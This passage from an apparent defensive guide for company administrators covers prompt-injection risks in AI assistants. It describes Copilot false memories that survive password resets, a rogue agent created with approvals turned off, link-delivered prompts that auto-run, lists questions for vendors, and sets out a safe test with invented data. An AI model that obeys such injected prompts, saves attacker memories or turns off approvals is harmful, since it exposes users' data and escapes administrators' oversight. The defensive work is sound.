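Memories need their own log entries. According to Varonis, saving a false memory in Copilot left no log entry that security tools would flag, and the memory remained after password changes and ended sessions. If Ana reports a bad link, an administrator who only resets her password could leave the attacker's instructions in place. The log should record which chat created each memory, schedule and agent, so that the administrator can find and delete them.

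Companies that buy an assistant depend on the vendor for most of these records. For Workspace Agents, OpenAI offers administrators an interface that shows every agent's configuration, updates and runs, and lets them suspend agents. An administrator could use it to look for a new agent that has approvals turned off and runs every five minutes, like the one AgentForger created.

### Questions for the vendor

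An administrator who can't inspect the code can ask:

1. Which web addresses, app links and messages can supply a prompt, and do any of them run it without a keypress?
2. When a prompt comes from a link, does your server block privileged tools, or do you rely on the model to refuse?
3. Can a prompt change approval settings, create a schedule or save a memory?
4. What exactly does each off switch disable? In Rovo's case, blocking one Jira app leaves chat and search available if another Jira app on the same site still has Rovo enabled.
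5. Can we export logs that show where each prompt came from and what the assistant fetched, changed and saved?
6. When you fix a flaw, will you tell us what you changed, which versions still have it and whether the person who reported it retested it?
7. Will you notify us about flaws that have no CVE number? CoSnitch has one, according to UNU (2026), but The Hacker News found none for either Rovo flaw as of 8 August.

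The administrator can check part of the first answer with a spare account that contains only invented data. From that account, they click a link containing a prompt for the assistant to open a harmless page on the company's own server. If the server records a visit before anyone presses Enter, the link auto-runs and the assistant can contact outside addresses. If no visit appears, the administrator has to check the chat, because the prompt may have run without opening the page.
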